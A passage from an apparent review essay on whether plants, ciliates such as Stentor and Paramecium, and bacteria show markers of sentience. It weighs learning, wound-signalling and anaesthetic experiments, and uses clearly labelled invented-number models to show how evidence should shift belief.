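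Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, replied that the original result was the surprising one. Seedlings of thale cress, a common laboratory plant, have barely begun to bend after an hour of light from one side. The peas' hour of light came mostly from overhead, and earlier sessions had drawn them the other way. Markel also compared images of the two set-ups and concluded that the cameras caused most of the apparent difference in background light. The light inside each maze was also much brighter than any light leaking in from neighbouring mazes. But Markel had used a different variety of pea and could not rule out that the original variety responds more strongly to light.

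Gagliano and colleagues are right that Markel's experiment was a poor test of learning. If light does not reliably steer a seedling, pairing it with a fan can show little about whether the seedling learns. But the experiment also casts doubt on the original result, which depends on every undisturbed seedling growing towards a single hour of light. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of older experiments on associative learning in plants, mostly from the 1960s, which found mixed results and no successful replication of the positive ones. For now, the evidence that peas can learn an association is much weaker than the evidence for sea anemones, where researchers twice found a clear difference between the effects of paired and unpaired stimuli.

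### Learning in genes, and counting the days

Other researchers have looked for signs of associative learning in plants' gene activity. *Sound as a stimulus in associative learning for heat stress in Arabidopsis* describes thale cress plants that received heat and music together for five days. On the sixth day, music alone increased the activity of genes that respond to heat. The researchers concede that music might have had this effect without training.

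Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, exposed tomato plants to ultrasound and watered them with a solution that mimics drought. Some plants received both treatments together, then just one of them five or ten days later. The researchers report that three of the four genes they followed then responded as if the plant had associated the two treatments. The experiment involved 168 plants, but each measurement came from only three. Plants certainly show lasting effects of stress, and no group received both treatments at separate times before the test, so the responses may reflect earlier exposure to two kinds of stress rather than an association.

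A more surprising claim is that *Mimosa* can count. Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, kept 18 cups of plants in a tent where the lights came on for 12 hours a day but stayed off every third day, and recorded the plants' movement with a camera. After about 15 days, the plants moved slightly more in the hours before dawn on days with light than on dark days. The pattern continued when the researchers shortened the day from 24 hours to 20. When they varied the day's length at random, the pattern partly held, at day lengths between 12 and 24 hours.

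In at least the first phase, the plants could have produced this pattern without counting. They had received one period of light in the 48 hours before each light day, but two in the 48 hours before the dark day. If plants move less after receiving more light, they would show the same pattern without anticipating anything. This does not explain why the pattern took two weeks to appear, though the plants' growth during that time might. All the plants lived in the same tent under the same schedule, and the researchers analysed them as a single group, so there was no comparison group. Vishton and Bartosh themselves say that the experiment needs repeating with more controls.

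### Signals from a wound

Nobody disputes that plants detect damage and respond to it. *Signaling Role of Glutamate in Plants* reports that when an insect bites a leaf of thale cress, the damaged veins release glutamate, which opens channels in the surface of nearby cells and lets calcium flow in. The rise in calcium spreads through the plant along with a change in voltage, and undamaged leaves switch on their defences. *Wound-Induced Systemic Responses and Their Coordination by Electrical Signals* puts the speed of the calcium signal at about 6 centimetres a minute. Mutants that lack GLR3.3, one of the channels glutamate opens, defend themselves poorly against insects.

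Glutamate is also the main chemical that excites neurons in the human brain, and the plant channels are related to the receptors there, which is why this sounds like a nervous system. But in a brain, one neuron releases glutamate across a tiny gap to a particular partner. In a leaf, according to *Diffusion and bulk flow of amino acids mediate calcium waves in plants*, the signal follows amino acids as they spread out from the wound and flow through the plant. The signal may not depend on glutamate in particular, since glycine, another amino acid, sets off calcium waves of about the same size. *Why did glutamate, GABA, and melatonin become intercellular signalling molecules in plants?* notes that some of the channels bind other amino acids more readily, and that one seems to respond mainly to methionine. *Glutathione triggers leaf-to-leaf, calcium-based plant defense signaling* reports that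 glutathione, a different kind of molecule, also triggers calcium signals.

Robinson, Blatt and colleagues (2023), in *Plants lack the functional neurotransmitters and signaling pathways required for sentience*, conclude that plant signalling only superficially resembles an animal's nervous system. The chemical differences alone don't rule out sentience, because a system built from other molecules might do the same job, but nothing in the wound response suggests that it does. A signal spreads from the damage, and the tissue it reaches prepares its defences. This is at most a counterpart of nociception. A similar response occurs even in unconscious people, whose skin still releases chemicals that attract immune cells when it is cut.

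*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* similarly distinguishes memory from consciousness. A plant can have a memory, in the broad sense of retaining information about past events, without being conscious of anything.

### Plants under anaesthetic

Botanists have known since the nineteenth century that ether stops *Mimosa* from folding its leaves and the Venus flytrap from closing. Yokawa and colleagues revived interest in 2018 with experiments in which anaesthetics stopped plants from moving. *Anaesthetics and plants* explains that the drugs block action potentials, brief electrical pulses that travel through plants as well as along nerves. It suggests that an anaesthetised plant may lose awareness as a person does.

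The effect of anaesthetics on plant movement is well established. Scherzer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*, traced it to an early step in the flytrap's response. When an insect touches a hair inside the trap, calcium rises in the hair, and a calcium signal and an action potential then spread into the rest of the trap. Under ether, a touch still raised calcium in the hair, but the signals did not spread.

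Ether's effect on these signals is enough to explain why the plants stop moving. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* explains that anaesthetics of this kind dissolve in fat, so they enter the membranes that surround all cells and also stick to the fatty parts of many proteins. Pavlovič (2024), in *Touch, light, wounding*, suspects that in plants they block the glutamate-sensitive channels that carry wound signals. The anaesthetics also interfere with seed germination. Seedlings under ether no longer bend towards light because the hormone auxin, which normally builds up on one side of the stem and makes it curve, is no longer redistributed properly.

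A drug that affects both people and plants may not work the same way in both. Lidocaine, the local anaesthetic that dentists use, numbs people by blocking sodium channels in nerves. Plants do not have these channels, but *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* reports that lidocaine stops *Mimosa* from folding its leaves. It has no effect on the Venus flytrap. In *Mimosa* it probably acts on something other than sodium channels, and nobody has yet measured whether it stops the electrical signal or only the folding.

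The neurophysiologist Andreas Draguhn has objected that anaesthetics affect too many proteins and other molecules for their effects on plants to reveal anything about consciousness. *Anaesthetics and plants* replies that this is no reason to exclude plants from research into how anaesthetics work. That is fair, and plants may well be useful for such research, but a plant's immobility under anaesthesia isn't evidence that it has lost awareness. We know that anaesthetics remove consciousness in people because people describe what they felt before and after. In plants we see only that movement stops, and it would stop whether or not the plant had been feeling anything. The finding that ether works on plants should therefore hardly change our estimate of how likely they are to be sentient.

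*Plant cognition after Darwin* compares these results with experiments on fish. The comparison is reasonable when a fish experiment shows only that a drug suppresses a response. But the eighth criterion requires an injured animal to seek out a painkiller or value getting it. A comparable experiment would let the roots of wounded and unwounded plants grow into either ordinary soil or soil containing lidocaine. If only the wounded plants grew more roots into the treated soil, the result would be hard to dismiss, unless lidocaine itself sped up root growth in wounded plants.

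### Are plants being held to a higher standard?

In *Plant Sentience?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023) argue that plant behaviour is less hardwired than most people assume and that scientists should start taking plant sentience seriously as a hypothesis, though they do not claim to have proved that plants feel. There are many examples of flexible behaviour. Vishton and Bartosh describe an experiment in which velvetleaf plants put more roots where they had fewer neighbours, and Farkas and colleagues mention that thale cress produces defensive toxins in response to the sound of caterpillars. In an earlier review, *Consciousness and Cognition in Plants* (2021), Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that whether an organism can move from place to place is a poor guide to whether it has a mind.

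The argument is strongest as a demand for consistency. Anyone who counts learning, trade-offs and responses to anaesthetics as evidence of sentience in a crab needs a reason not to count them in a plant. Plants' lack of neurons is not enough of a reason unless someone has shown that feeling requires neurons. Andrews's complaint that present theories of consciousness rest almost entirely on humans also applies here. In *Plant sentience revisited*, Calvo and Segundo-Ortin accuse their critics of this double standard, and also warn against describing plants as if they were people or animals.

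In an earlier article, described in Mongabay's *Are plants conscious?* (2019), the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued that consciousness requires a structurally complex brain, that plants have nothing resembling one, and that the experiments on *Mimosa* and peas were unsound. Gagliano replied that scientists cannot simply apply criteria for animal consciousness to plants. This is a fair objection to requiring a brain, but it also weakens the case for plant consciousness, because the learning experiments take their methods, and much of their significance, from research on animals.

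Mallatt, Robinson, Taiz, Draguhn and colleagues object that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo offer a false choice between hardwired plants and sentient ones. The human immune system, for example, is flexible enough to respond to germs that no human has met before and can remember them for decades, but few people think it feels anything. The critics also say that an extraordinary claim carries the full burden of proof, that the plants' behaviour has simpler explanations, and that the argument implies that individual cells are conscious, a separate and even more disputed idea.

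Some of the dispute is about words. The biologist Carel ten Cate, who studies bird cognition, objects that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo use "cognitive" more loosely than animal researchers do, which makes plant behaviour seem more complex than it is. *Plant emotion revisited* proposes that plants have emotions but adds that these need not be conscious, so a plant could have an emotion in this sense without being sentient.

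The complexity researcher Ricard Solé thinks plants are unlikely to have evolved the complex cognition needed for sentience, because they are rooted in one place and cope with their surroundings largely by changing shape. This argument assumes that sentience needs complex cognition, which is doubtful if a simple pain can occur without planning or memory.

### Birch's argument from development

Birch argues that time-lapse films should not persuade anyone that a growing bean shoot feels, even though the films make it look as if it is searching for something to climb.

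1. Animal embryos also develop flexibly. Their cells exchange chemical and electrical signals, coordinate with one another and adjust to their circumstances, and time-lapse films of them are just as impressive.
2. Nobody treats this as evidence that embryos feel. An animal becomes sentient as a result of its development, and its feelings do not guide that development. There are rare exceptions, as when a person decides to take testosterone, but these depend on human technology.
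3. Someone could speculate that embryos have a second kind of sentience, which needs no neurons and guides growth before the nervous system forms. But there is no evidence for this, and it would be wrong to base precautions on it.
4. The same standard should apply to plants. Flexible growth is therefore not evidence that they are sentient either.

On Birch's view, the defenders of plant sentience are the ones applying a double standard, because they count something as evidence in plants that nobody counts as evidence in animals.

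One could reply that a pea grows towards light much as an animal walks towards food, so growth may count as behaviour in a plant even if it counts only as development in an animal. I think this is partly right. If a pea really had learned that a fan predicts light, it would be strange to dismiss the result because the pea showed its learning by growing. But Birch's argument would still apply to growth that merely adjusts to circumstances, which is what most of the films show. The argument doesn't apply to *Mimosa*, because folding a leaf isn't growth, but its habituation is very weak evidence.

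Birch also sets plant researchers two challenges. The first is to produce results like those that changed opinions about invertebrates, such as Crook's experiment, in which injured octopuses tended the wound and came to prefer the place where they had received an anaesthetic. That experiment lacked a control, but nobody has reported anything as good in a plant. The second challenge is to find a structure in plants that could plausibly support feeling. Some researchers compare the central complex in insects and the vertical lobe in octopuses to parts of vertebrate brains, but Birch sees nothing analogous in plants. He therefore counts plants as neither sentience candidates nor investigation priorities.

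Calvo and Segundo-Ortin's reply to their critics covers the physiological evidence as well as double standards, so it bears on the second challenge. But the known signals don't meet that challenge, because they show that information can travel through a plant, not that anything in the plant brings it together and evaluates it. A defender could object that the second challenge assumes that feeling needs something like a brain. The first doesn't, since a plant could pass a test of wound-tending or painkiller-seeking whatever it was made of.

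### What plants imply about the markers

The neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund agrees that the experiments give no scientific reason to think that plants are sentient, but asks why complex behaviour should count as evidence of feeling in animals if it does not in plants. Gutfreund thinks that the dispute exposes a weakness in the whole science of animal consciousness, and that the scientific method cannot determine which organisms are sentient.

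Dung (2023), in *From animal to plant sentience*, argues that the plant behaviour Segundo-Ortin and Calvo review would not be enough evidence of sentience by the standards researchers apply to animals. But if plants did turn out to have a supposed indicator of sentience, it would be unclear whether to conclude that plants are sentient or that the indicator is a bad one.

If someone repeated the pea experiment successfully, anyone who remained sure that peas feel nothing would have to accept that learning is more common among non-sentient organisms than it seemed, which would make it weaker evidence of sentience in other organisms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person gives sea anemones a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, and thinks that 90 per cent of sentient organisms can learn a simple association but only 10 per cent of non-sentient ones can. Learning is then nine times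 as likely in a sentient organism, so finding it in anemones raises their chance of sentience to 50 per cent. If the pea result leads this person to raise the estimate for non-sentient organisms from 10 to 45 per cent, the same learning in anemones supports a chance of only 18 per cent.

Gutfreund's conclusion goes further than this. Plants weaken a marker of sentience only if they show it themselves, and there is no good evidence that they weigh remembered options, as bumblebees do, or seek out painkillers. A successful repeat of the pea experiment would therefore weaken the case for sentience in anemones far more than in bees.

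## Stentor and Paramecium: learning in a single cell

The sensitive plant's habituation involves many cells, but a single cell can habituate too. The best evidence comes from *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped ciliate that lives in ponds. It grows to about a millimetre long, anchors its narrow end to a surface and draws food into its wide end with beating hairs called cilia. *Paramecium*, another ciliate, swims freely and eats bacteria. Biologists have argued for over a century about whether either can also learn that one event predicts another.

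### Jennings's irritated cell

In the early twentieth century, many biologists followed the physiologist Jacques Loeb in explaining the behaviour of microbes by tropisms, fixed movements towards or away from things such as light and chemicals. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings thought this explanation was incomplete. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), he described how *Stentor roeseli* responds to continued irritation. At first it bends away. If the irritation continues, it reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts, and finally lets go of its anchor and swims off. The irritation stayed the same, so Jennings reasoned that something inside the cell had changed. He tried to rule out fatigue and treated the sequence as a simple kind of learning.

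Jennings also thought that if an amoeba were a large animal, people would credit it with pleasure, pain and hunger for the same reasons they credit a dog with them (quoted in Money, 2026, *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*). That may be true, but it could mean either that people underrate amoebas or that they attribute such states to large animals too readily.

In 1967 two researchers reported that they could not reproduce Jennings's sequence, and most experts dismissed his finding. But the two had used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which moves about more. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) presents this as an example of how uncritically biologists accept evidence against complex behaviour in microbes. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena tested the species Jennings had used and saw the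 same responses. Individual cells varied a lot, but they tended to use the milder responses first.

Williams, in *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, quotes the cell biologist Wallace Marshall, who says that the cell can choose among several responses in a defined order. At the last stage, though, the choice between contracting and detaching looked like a fair coin toss. If irritation built up inside the cell like a worsening discomfort, detachment should become more likely with each contraction, but the odds appeared to stay even. The sequence also differs from habituation and conditioning, because nothing in it shows that the cell would act differently the next time.

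### Gelber's baited wire

The psychologist Beatrice Gelber began training *Paramecium aurelia* as a graduate student and published the first results in 1952. She repeatedly dipped a wire into the dish for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria on every third trial. After training, she dipped in a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. More clung than before training, while an untrained group showed no such increase. In a second experiment, cells exposed only to a clean wire did not learn to cling to it, so the learning depended on the bacteria.

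Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the wire could have left bacteria behind in the water, and that the cells might have gathered around this food without learning anything about the wire. Jensen found large numbers of bacteria near the wire after training, but not farther away. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the dish between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. In 1958 Katz and Deterline repeated the experiment and got Gelber's result, but it disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously after the last training trial. They took this to mean that the stirring had dispersed the leftover food.

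Gershman and colleagues argue instead that spreading bacteria through the dish made the wire a worse guide to food, and that animals stop responding to a signal that no longer predicts anything. They conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated conditioning. But animals normally need repeated experience to learn that a signal has become useless, and these cells were stirred only once. Leftover bacteria explain the result at least as well. The psychologist James McConnell objected more simply in 1966 that even a well-trained rat might not run a maze if someone had just shaken it.

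A better argument for Gelber is that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark. If they had been following chemicals from leftover bacteria, darkness should have made no difference, unless it changed how they swam. Still, the 1952 experiments had no group that was exposed to the wire and the bacteria at separate times. Moving the trained cells to a fresh dish before testing them would also have helped. Some *Paramecium* biologists remain doubtful, according to The Scientist.

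### Other attempts to condition a cell

A later experiment did include an unpaired group. Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, gave single cells of *Paramecium caudatum* a vibration from a loudspeaker followed by an electric shock. The shock makes a cell jerk backwards and spin. The vibration alone did not do this at first, but after repeated pairings the cells increasingly jerked during the vibration, before the shock arrived. Cells that received the same vibrations and shocks at separate times showed no lasting increase.

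*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* argues that the experiment did not rule out pseudo-conditioning, in which shocks make an organism react more strongly to everything. But the unpaired group should have controlled for this, so the experiment is better evidence of conditioning than Gelber's. Other attempts to train *Paramecium* with shock or heat have had inconsistent results.

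A simple control undermined one supposed example of learning. In 1940 French put *Paramecium* in a narrow tube and found that the cells got faster at escaping by swimming down. Some researchers took this to mean that the cells had learned which way was out. In 1994 Hinkle and Wood tried a similar test with *Stentor* and found that the cells swam down more and more even when the exit was at the top.

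More recent claims concern amoebae. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* reports that *Amoeba proteus* moved differently after exposure to an electric field together with a chemical that attracts it, and that the change lasted 44 minutes on average. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* extends the finding to three species and more than 2,000 cells, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But a crawling amoeba might keep going in one direction just because its internal structure is already set up to move that way, so the most important comparison is with cells exposed to the field and the chemical separately. By contrast, the slime mould *Physarum*, an enormous cell with many nuclei, has yet to show convincing associative learning, according to The Transmitter.

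### Tapping a dish once a minute

Habituation in *Stentor coeruleus* is much less controversial. A cell that contracts protects itself but cannot feed until it has stretched out again, which takes about a minute. Ignoring harmless bumps therefore gives it more time to feed.

In *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2023), Rajan, Makushok and colleagues clamped a steel ruler at one end and taped a dish of cells on top. An electromagnet pulled the ruler's free end down by a set distance, usually 4.0 or 5.3 millimetres, to jolt the dish. The cells had eight hours to settle, then received a jolt once a minute while a microscope camera recorded which ones contracted.

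The proportion of cells that contracted fell gradually, but most individual cells changed abruptly. The researchers searched each cell's record for the point where its rate of contraction dropped most sharply. They found one clear drop in 20 of 22 cells, and no cell had a second. So the population habituated gradually because its cells switched at different times.

Cells switched sooner when the taps were weaker or more frequent. When the taps came every 1.2 seconds, the cells stopped responding within two and a half minutes. Once a cell had switched, it hardly ever switched back while the taps continued. But when the researchers stopped tapping for 15 minutes, 90 per cent of the habituated cells became fully responsive again, switching back more than a hundred times faster than they did during the taps. Rajan and colleagues compare this with a watchdog timer, an electronic device that acts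 only when an expected signal fails to arrive. But when the researchers left out a tap, none of the cells contracted at the moment it was due, which suggests that they were not expecting it.

Fatigue cannot explain the habituation, because a strong tap still makes a habituated cell contract. In 1969 David Wood also found that habituation depends on how many taps a cell has received, not how many times it has contracted. Sensory adaptation is harder to rule out. A tap opens channels in the cell's membrane and changes the voltage across it. If the change is large enough, it triggers an action potential, calcium flows in, and the cell contracts. Wood found that during habituation the first voltage change shrinks while the action potential stays almost the same. The cell seems to stop contracting because it becomes less sensitive to touch.

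In an animal, this would usually count as sensory adaptation rather than learning. But *Stentor* has no separate sense organ, and stimulating one part of its surface habituates the whole cell, so the distinction may not work well for a single cell. The organisers of a November 2026 workshop (McGivernLab, *Events*) consider it unresolved whether methods and theories from animal research carry over to microorganisms.

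### Learning faster without new proteins

Animals generally need to make new proteins to form lasting memories. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) tested whether *Stentor* does too, using two drugs that block protein synthesis. The treated cells habituated faster than usual and stayed habituated for longer.

This makes sense if the cell habituates by inactivating its touch receptors. Making new receptors would then restore its sensitivity, so a cell that couldn't make them would lose its response sooner and recover it later. Protein synthesis would help the cell forget rather than learn. Marshall's 2025 conference abstract, *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*, describes a model of this kind, in which the cell recycles receptors quickly but makes and degrades them slowly.

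The 2026 experiments also suggest how the receptors change. Extra calcium in the water improved learning, while drugs that interfere with adding or removing phosphate groups on proteins made it worse. The proteins that changed during learning and forgetting included relatives of CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons use to strengthen their connections. The drug KN-93, which blocks CaMKII, made habituation slower and less complete. According to Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, the cells habituated faster when the researchers reduced the amount of one calcium-binding protein.

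In a news release about the research, the University of California, San Francisco, describes a definite sequence in which calcium enters the cell and triggers CaMKII, which then tags other proteins. But KN-93 also blocks some calcium channels, so it might impair learning by keeping calcium out. The evidence that calcium and phosphate tags are involved is stronger than the evidence for CaMKII.

When a habituated cell divided, its daughters were still habituated. UCSF describes this as passing on knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the daughters split their parent's membrane and inherit its insensitive receptors.

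Even if *Stentor* and human neurons use the same enzyme, CaMKII, this would not be evidence that *Stentor* feels. Neurons use CaMKII for learning that people are aware of, and probably also for learning that they aren't aware of. The enzyme may be an old mechanism for changing how a cell responds, whatever else the cell does.

### A fast memory and a slow one

In 1969 Wood also noticed that *Stentor* habituates faster the second time. After a group of cells had stopped responding to taps, rested and recovered, it took fewer taps to make them stop responding again. However, the cells may not have fully recovered, which could also explain the faster habituation.

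*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (*eLife*, 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers tapped cells 60 times, let them rest for one, two, three or five hours, then tapped them another 60 times. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart. The researchers followed 100 cells for each of the 12 combinations of tap interval and rest length. With taps a minute apart and an hour's rest, a typical cell took 11 taps to fall to half its initial response in the first series, and about a third fewer in the second.

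To check whether incomplete recovery could explain this, the researchers used the idea of a leaky integrator, a memory that works like a bucket with a hole. Each tap adds water, which drains away between taps, and the fuller the bucket, the less likely the cell is to contract. If a cell had only one bucket, the water level would be its only record of past taps. If two cells had the same chance of contracting, the next tap would then reduce it by the same amount in both, even if one was in its second series. But the two series differed in all 12 conditions. One of the paper's reviewers had long suspected that the effect was just incomplete recovery, and found this result strong evidence that it was not.

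The researchers propose that a fast memory fills a slower one, which then makes the fast one easier to fill. Here is a small version with invented numbers. Let *x* be the fast memory and *z* the slow one, both starting at zero, and let the chance of contracting be 1 − *x*. With a tap every minute, their values at the next tap are

new *x* = 0.97 × [*x* + (0.1 + 0.3*z*) × (1 − *x*)]

new *z* = 0.997 × [*z* + 0.05*x*]

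The fast memory decays by 3 per cent a minute and the slow one by 0.3 per cent. Nothing is added to either during a rest. The slow memory affects contraction only by increasing how much the cell learns from each tap. The table shows the chance of contracting in a first series of 20 taps, and in a second series that follows a short or a long rest.

| Tap | First series | Second series, after 1 hour | Second series, after 5 hours |
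|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 67% | 84% |
| 3 | 82% | 53% | 71% |
| 5 | 68% | 34% | 52% |
| 10 | 42% | 14% | 25% |

In the first series, the chance of a response falls from 68 per cent at the fifth tap to 61 per cent at the sixth. After an hour's rest, it falls faster, from 67 per cent at the second tap to 53 per cent at the third. After five hours, the fast memory has gone and the cell responds fully again, but it still learns faster than it did at first. In the real cells, too, how far a cell had recovered was a poor predictor of how much faster it relearned.

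An hour after the first series of taps, cells tapped every minute had recovered about 70 per cent of their initial response, and cells tapped every three minutes only about 33 per cent. This is further evidence against a single memory that leaks over time, because more frequent taps would fill it more and it should then take longer to drain. A chain of memories that leak at different rates can explain the result.

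*Stentor*'s memory is more complicated than its learning to ignore a few taps would suggest, but two slowly changing chemicals could store all the memory in the equations. This kind of memory gives no particular reason to think that the taps feel like anything to the cell.

### A weak tap before a strong one

In 2026 Samuel Gershman's laboratory at Harvard reported that *Stentor* may also be able to learn associations. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes the experiment. Cells received a weak tap, which made only some of them contract, and a strong tap one second later. The pair came every 45 seconds, which gave the cells time to stretch out again. After the first ten pairs, the cells contracted at the weak tap, but this response faded as the pairs continued.

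If the cells had learned that the weak tap predicts the strong one, they would start contracting at the weak tap, before the strong one came. The later decline could be habituation to both taps. But the strong taps could also sensitise a cell, making it contract at any tap, however weak. This is a serious worry because the two taps differ only in strength.

The result depends on the control groups, which Refractor does not describe. The experiment should include the usual unpaired group and a group that gets the strong tap a second before the weak one. If the cells have learned that the weak tap predicts the strong one, both control groups should respond less strongly to the weak tap than the cells that received it first.

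### Neurons that learn alone

Some neurons can also be conditioned individually. In 2002 Björn Brembs and colleagues reported conditioning B51, a neuron that helps control feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia*. They removed the neuron, kept it alive in a dish and made it fire with an electric current. Immediately afterwards they gave it a puff of dopamine, which carries the reward signal when the slug learns about food. After several rounds, the neuron fired more easily. Neurons that received dopamine after a delay did not change in this way.

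This resembles operant conditioning, with firing as the action and dopamine as the reward, except that the researchers triggered the firing themselves. In an operant experiment, the animal has to act before it gets the reward.

Individual neurons also play a role in classical conditioning. *Learning in a simple biological system* describes work on another sea slug, *Hermissenda*, which normally moves towards light. Pairing light with an electric current in a single light-sensitive cell was enough to make the slug less attracted to light. Mammals can learn to blink at a fixed time after a signal, just before a puff of air reaches the eye. Gershman and colleagues cite evidence that Purkinje cells, a type of neuron in the cerebellum, store the length of this interval inside the cell rather than in its connections.

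These findings affect how we interpret learning in whole animals. When a slug or an anemone learns an association, the essential change may take place in one cell, while the rest of the animal only delivers the signals and carries out the response. The animal may not need to combine information from across its nervous system.

### Weaker evidence, or more candidates?

One response is that conditioning is poor evidence of feeling in any organism, because if a *Paramecium* and a neuron in a dish can both be conditioned, conditioning can't require much complexity. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, so there was never a good reason to expect only nervous systems to learn associations.

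The opposite response is that single cells are better candidates for sentience than previously thought. Andrews complains that researchers explain away a marker of sentience when it turns up in an animal they have already dismissed, and this complaint applies equally to ciliates.

Both responses can be reasonable, depending on what a person believed beforehand. Suppose two people start out giving equal odds to two hypotheses. The first is that all organisms that feel, and no others, can learn associations. The second is that this kind of learning has nothing to do with feeling, and half of all organisms can do it. Suppose also that good experiments show that *Stentor* can learn associations. The table, which uses invented numbers, compares the two people, one of whom initially gave *Stentor* a 1 per cent chance of feeling and the other 30 per cent. Both initially gave sea anemones 10 per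 cent, and both already know that anemones can learn associations. That knowledge raised their estimate for anemones to 25 per cent, but it lowered the chance of the first hypothesis from 50 to 17 per cent, because anemones were unlikely to be able to learn if that hypothesis was true.

| | Started at 1% for *Stentor* | Started at 30% for *Stentor* |
|---|---|---|
| New chance that *Stentor* feels | 1.4% | 38% |
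| New chance that only feeling organisms can learn associations (was 17%) | 0.4% | 11% |
| New chance that sea anemones feel (was 25%) | 10% | 20% |

The first person hardly changes their mind about *Stentor* but almost gives up the idea that learning requires feeling. The second comes to think *Stentor* somewhat more likely to feel. Yet both become less confident that anemones feel. On these numbers, the *Stentor* result would strengthen the case that anemones feel only for someone who already thought *Stentor* more likely than not to feel.

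Isolated neurons strengthen the sceptical response for most people, because hardly anyone thinks that a neuron in a dish feels pleasure when it receives dopamine. Someone who believes that every cell is conscious could accept that it does, but a human brain would then contain billions of subjects besides the person. Others could treat learning as evidence only in whole organisms that have to find food and avoid danger for themselves, which would include *Stentor* but exclude the neuron. The evidence would then depend on living independently as much as on learning, though, and plenty of organisms live independently without anyone thinking they feel.

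For now, these findings have limited practical effect on the eight criteria. Birch's team already excludes habituation and the simple pairing of overlapping stimuli, so neither the tapping experiments nor the conditioning of *Paramecium* would count. Nobody has shown unlimited associative learning, Ginsburg and Jablonka's more demanding test, in a single cell.

The paired taps could be more troublesome because the weak tap is over before the strong one arrives. This looks like trace conditioning, which *C. elegans* has failed and which people seem to do better when they are aware of the stimuli. If the result holds up, trace conditioning will become weaker evidence of feeling for anyone who is confident that *Stentor* feels nothing. But calcium from the weak tap may still be in the cell a second later, when the strong one comes, so the two events would overlap inside the cell. Researchers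 could measure how long the calcium takes to return to its resting level, then test whether the cells still learn when the gap between taps is longer than that.

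## Bacteria and the claim that every cell is conscious

*Stentor* is very large for a single cell. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long and has no nucleus, yet it swims towards food and away from harmful chemicals. Biologists can explain this behaviour almost entirely in terms of a few proteins. The psychologist Arthur Reber and several colleagues nevertheless think that *E. coli* and every other living cell have feelings.

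### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims with several long filaments called flagella, each with a motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a run. When the motors switch to clockwise, the flagella separate and the cell tumbles, which points it in a new direction. A run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second (Krembel, Colin and Sourjik, 2015, *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*).

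*Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that a swimming bacterium is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends. Instead, it compares the present concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration has risen, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards food last longer than its runs away from it. Over many runs, it drifts towards the food without ever aiming at it. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis.

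*Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* describes how a signal gets from the outside of the cell to the motors:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind chemicals from the water. There are about 10,000 of them, and they sit together in large clusters. A linking protein, CheW, connects them to an enzyme called CheA.
2. CheA attaches phosphate groups to itself and quickly passes them to a small protein, CheY.
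3. CheY with a phosphate group drifts to a motor and binds to it. This makes the motor more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
4. When a receptor binds an attractant, such as a nutrient, it suppresses CheA. Another enzyme, CheZ, keeps removing phosphate from CheY, so the signal to tumble fades and the run continues. A repellent makes CheA more active, so the cell tumbles sooner.

Bacteria can respond when the share of their receptors bound to a chemical changes by only about one part in a thousand, according to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*.

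### A memory a few seconds long

With these four steps alone, a cell in nutrient-rich water would rarely tumble, even if it was swimming away from the richest part. Two more enzymes prevent this by adjusting the receptors to the current concentration. CheR makes inactive receptors more active by adding methyl groups, small clusters of carbon and hydrogen atoms, and CheB makes active receptors less active by removing methyl groups. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains that these changes return the signal to an intermediate level, at which the cell alternates between runs and tumbles.

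Adding and removing methyl groups takes seconds after a weak stimulus and minutes after a strong one. The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while the chemicals bound to the receptors reflect the concentration now. The cell uses the difference between the two to detect whether conditions are improving.

A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *c* be the concentration of attractant, on a scale where each doubling adds 1, and let *m* be the cell's memory of it. Then

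tumbles per second = 2^(*m* − *c*)

and every second *m* closes 40 per cent of the gap between itself and *c*. The table shows what happens when the concentration suddenly doubles and then stays the same.

| Seconds after the doubling | Gap between *c* and *m* | Tumbles per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

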